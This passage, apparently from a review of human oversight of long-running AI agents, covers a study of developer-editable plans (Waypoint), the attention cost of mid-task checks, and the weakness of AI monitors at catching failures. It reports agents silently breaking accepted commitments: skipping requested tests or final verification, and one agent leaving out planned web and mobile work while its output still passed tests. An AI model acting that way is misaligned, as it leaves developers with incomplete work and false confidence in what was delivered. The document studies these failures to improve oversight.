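Finding an error early doesn't help if the agent then repeats it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The fault typically occurred 18% of the way through. Restarting the agents from just before the fault would have been enough to prevent the failure in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, so the agents would have made the same mistake again. These are the model's judgments, which nobody tested by rerunning the tasks, but they are a reason to check the plan first.

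Coding agents already offer a plan mode, in which the user approves a plan before the agent changes any code. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten practitioners about this mode, and six described skimming plans or passing through them quickly. One said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved them 30 minutes later on.

The Waypoint system turns the agent's plan into a document that developers can edit and comment on. The document lists what the agent could not inspect, the assumptions it is making, the alternatives it rejected, and the criteria each phase of the work must meet. Each criterion names either a test with its expected result or something a person has to judge. The developer can reject an assumption or add a criterion, and must accept the plan before the agent starts coding.

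Sixteen developers each planned two features for an unfamiliar bookmark manager: a trash folder for deleted bookmarks and a way to reorder bookmarks within a list. They used Waypoint for one feature and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex for the other. Agents then carried out all 32 accepted plans without human help. Felder and colleagues followed up on the developers' own requests about behavior, design or testing that had made it into an accepted plan. One such commitment was to keep deleted bookmarks for 30 days and show how many days remained.

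| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing and revising the plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Developers' requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Commitments the agent kept | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Average time for the agent to carry out the plan | 15.0 minutes | 21.7 minutes |
| Average cost of carrying out the plan | $3.29 | $4.15 |

All 32 results passed the researchers' tests of the required behavior, so those tests revealed none of the nine broken commitments. One agent's work in the ordinary plan mode passed even though the agent stopped after the server code and left out the planned web and mobile changes. Six of the seven commitments broken in the ordinary mode concerned testing, final verification or delivering the work in stages. One developer had asked the agent to compare the result with every requirement at the end, but the agent did not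 do so.

Much of Waypoint's advantage could come from its instructions to the agent to test each criterion and record the evidence while coding, rather than from the review itself. The two sets of commitments also differed, and they came from only 13 of the developers.

Developers were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan (3.88 out of 5, compared with 3.38), but they did no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan. Several displays in earlier experiments similarly raised confidence without a measured gain in understanding. The work still needed a check at the end, even after a developer had accepted the plan. Of the 210 criteria in the Waypoint plans, 49 needed a person's judgment, and nobody had made those judgments when the agents finished.

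### The attention that checks take

People delegate a task so they can think about something else, and every check during the task makes that harder. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that checking each step can turn automation into a stream of approval prompts. Research on permission prompts and browser warnings suggests that people may come to approve such prompts by habit. The confirmation experiment partly supports this objection to frequent checks, since participants apparently did more work themselves to save the agent's time.

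A check takes longer when the user has left the screen than it did in the experiment, because the agent has to wait for them to come back. The model includes the time a user spends confirming but not this wait. In the ten-step example, the halfway check is worthwhile only if the wait and the confirmation together take less than about 29 seconds, and a user in a meeting will take much longer than that. If each step took the agent five minutes, the limit would be over six minutes, so pausing makes more sense in slow tasks. An agent could also send its question and keep working, at the risk of having to redo more, but none of these studies tested that.

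Without checks during the task, the user has to verify the work later, when there is more to go through. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that delegation moves this work instead of removing it. A scheduled check can also free attention, because a user who knows the agent will call them doesn't have to keep watching. About 77% of participants in the confirmation experiment disagreed that the checks disrupted their work, although they had nothing else to do. In the *Hedwig* (2026) survey of 21 experienced coding-agent users, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

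Calling the user only when something goes wrong would take the least attention, but it requires a program that can reliably detect problems. When Zhao and colleagues had an AI model monitor runs in progress, it flagged fewer than 9% of failures before the agent reached the point from which it never recovered. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in finished runs, and even the best found it in less than a third of them. Risky actions can also be hard to recognize. A simple text search missed 77% of the unsafe actions that the same researchers found in agents' records. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends saving human attention for serious changes that are hard to reverse, moments of high uncertainty, and actions that affect other people. The confirmation model would miss many of these because it considers only time, so its designers suggest adding mandatory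 checks before high-stakes actions.

### When one check at the end is enough

A single check at the end is enough for a short task that is easy to undo and whose result is easy to inspect, such as changing the wording of a button. When a task has few steps, an early error can spoil little later work. If the user can undo the result, a mistake only means redoing the task. If the result is easy to inspect, the user can check it without searching through the agent's steps.

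The need for checks during the task is less clear when an agent fills a shopping cart. Participants in the confirmation study saw this as a simple task that needed few checks, although agents often got it wrong. But the finished cart shows every item on one page, and the user hasn't paid yet, so one look before paying may well be enough. The check has to come before payment because paying is a single step that can be hard to reverse.

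Automatic feedback during the task also reduces the need for a person to step in. Rahman and colleagues found that after making a mistake, agents still solved 72% of software repairs but only 19% of the other command-line tasks. They attribute the difference to tests and error messages, which caught mistakes that the agents' own reasoning had missed.

Users can also divide a long task into short ones. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed did this while planning with the agent, partly to make the results easier to test. Users can then inspect the result of each part before starting the next, and can start each part when they have time to check its result.
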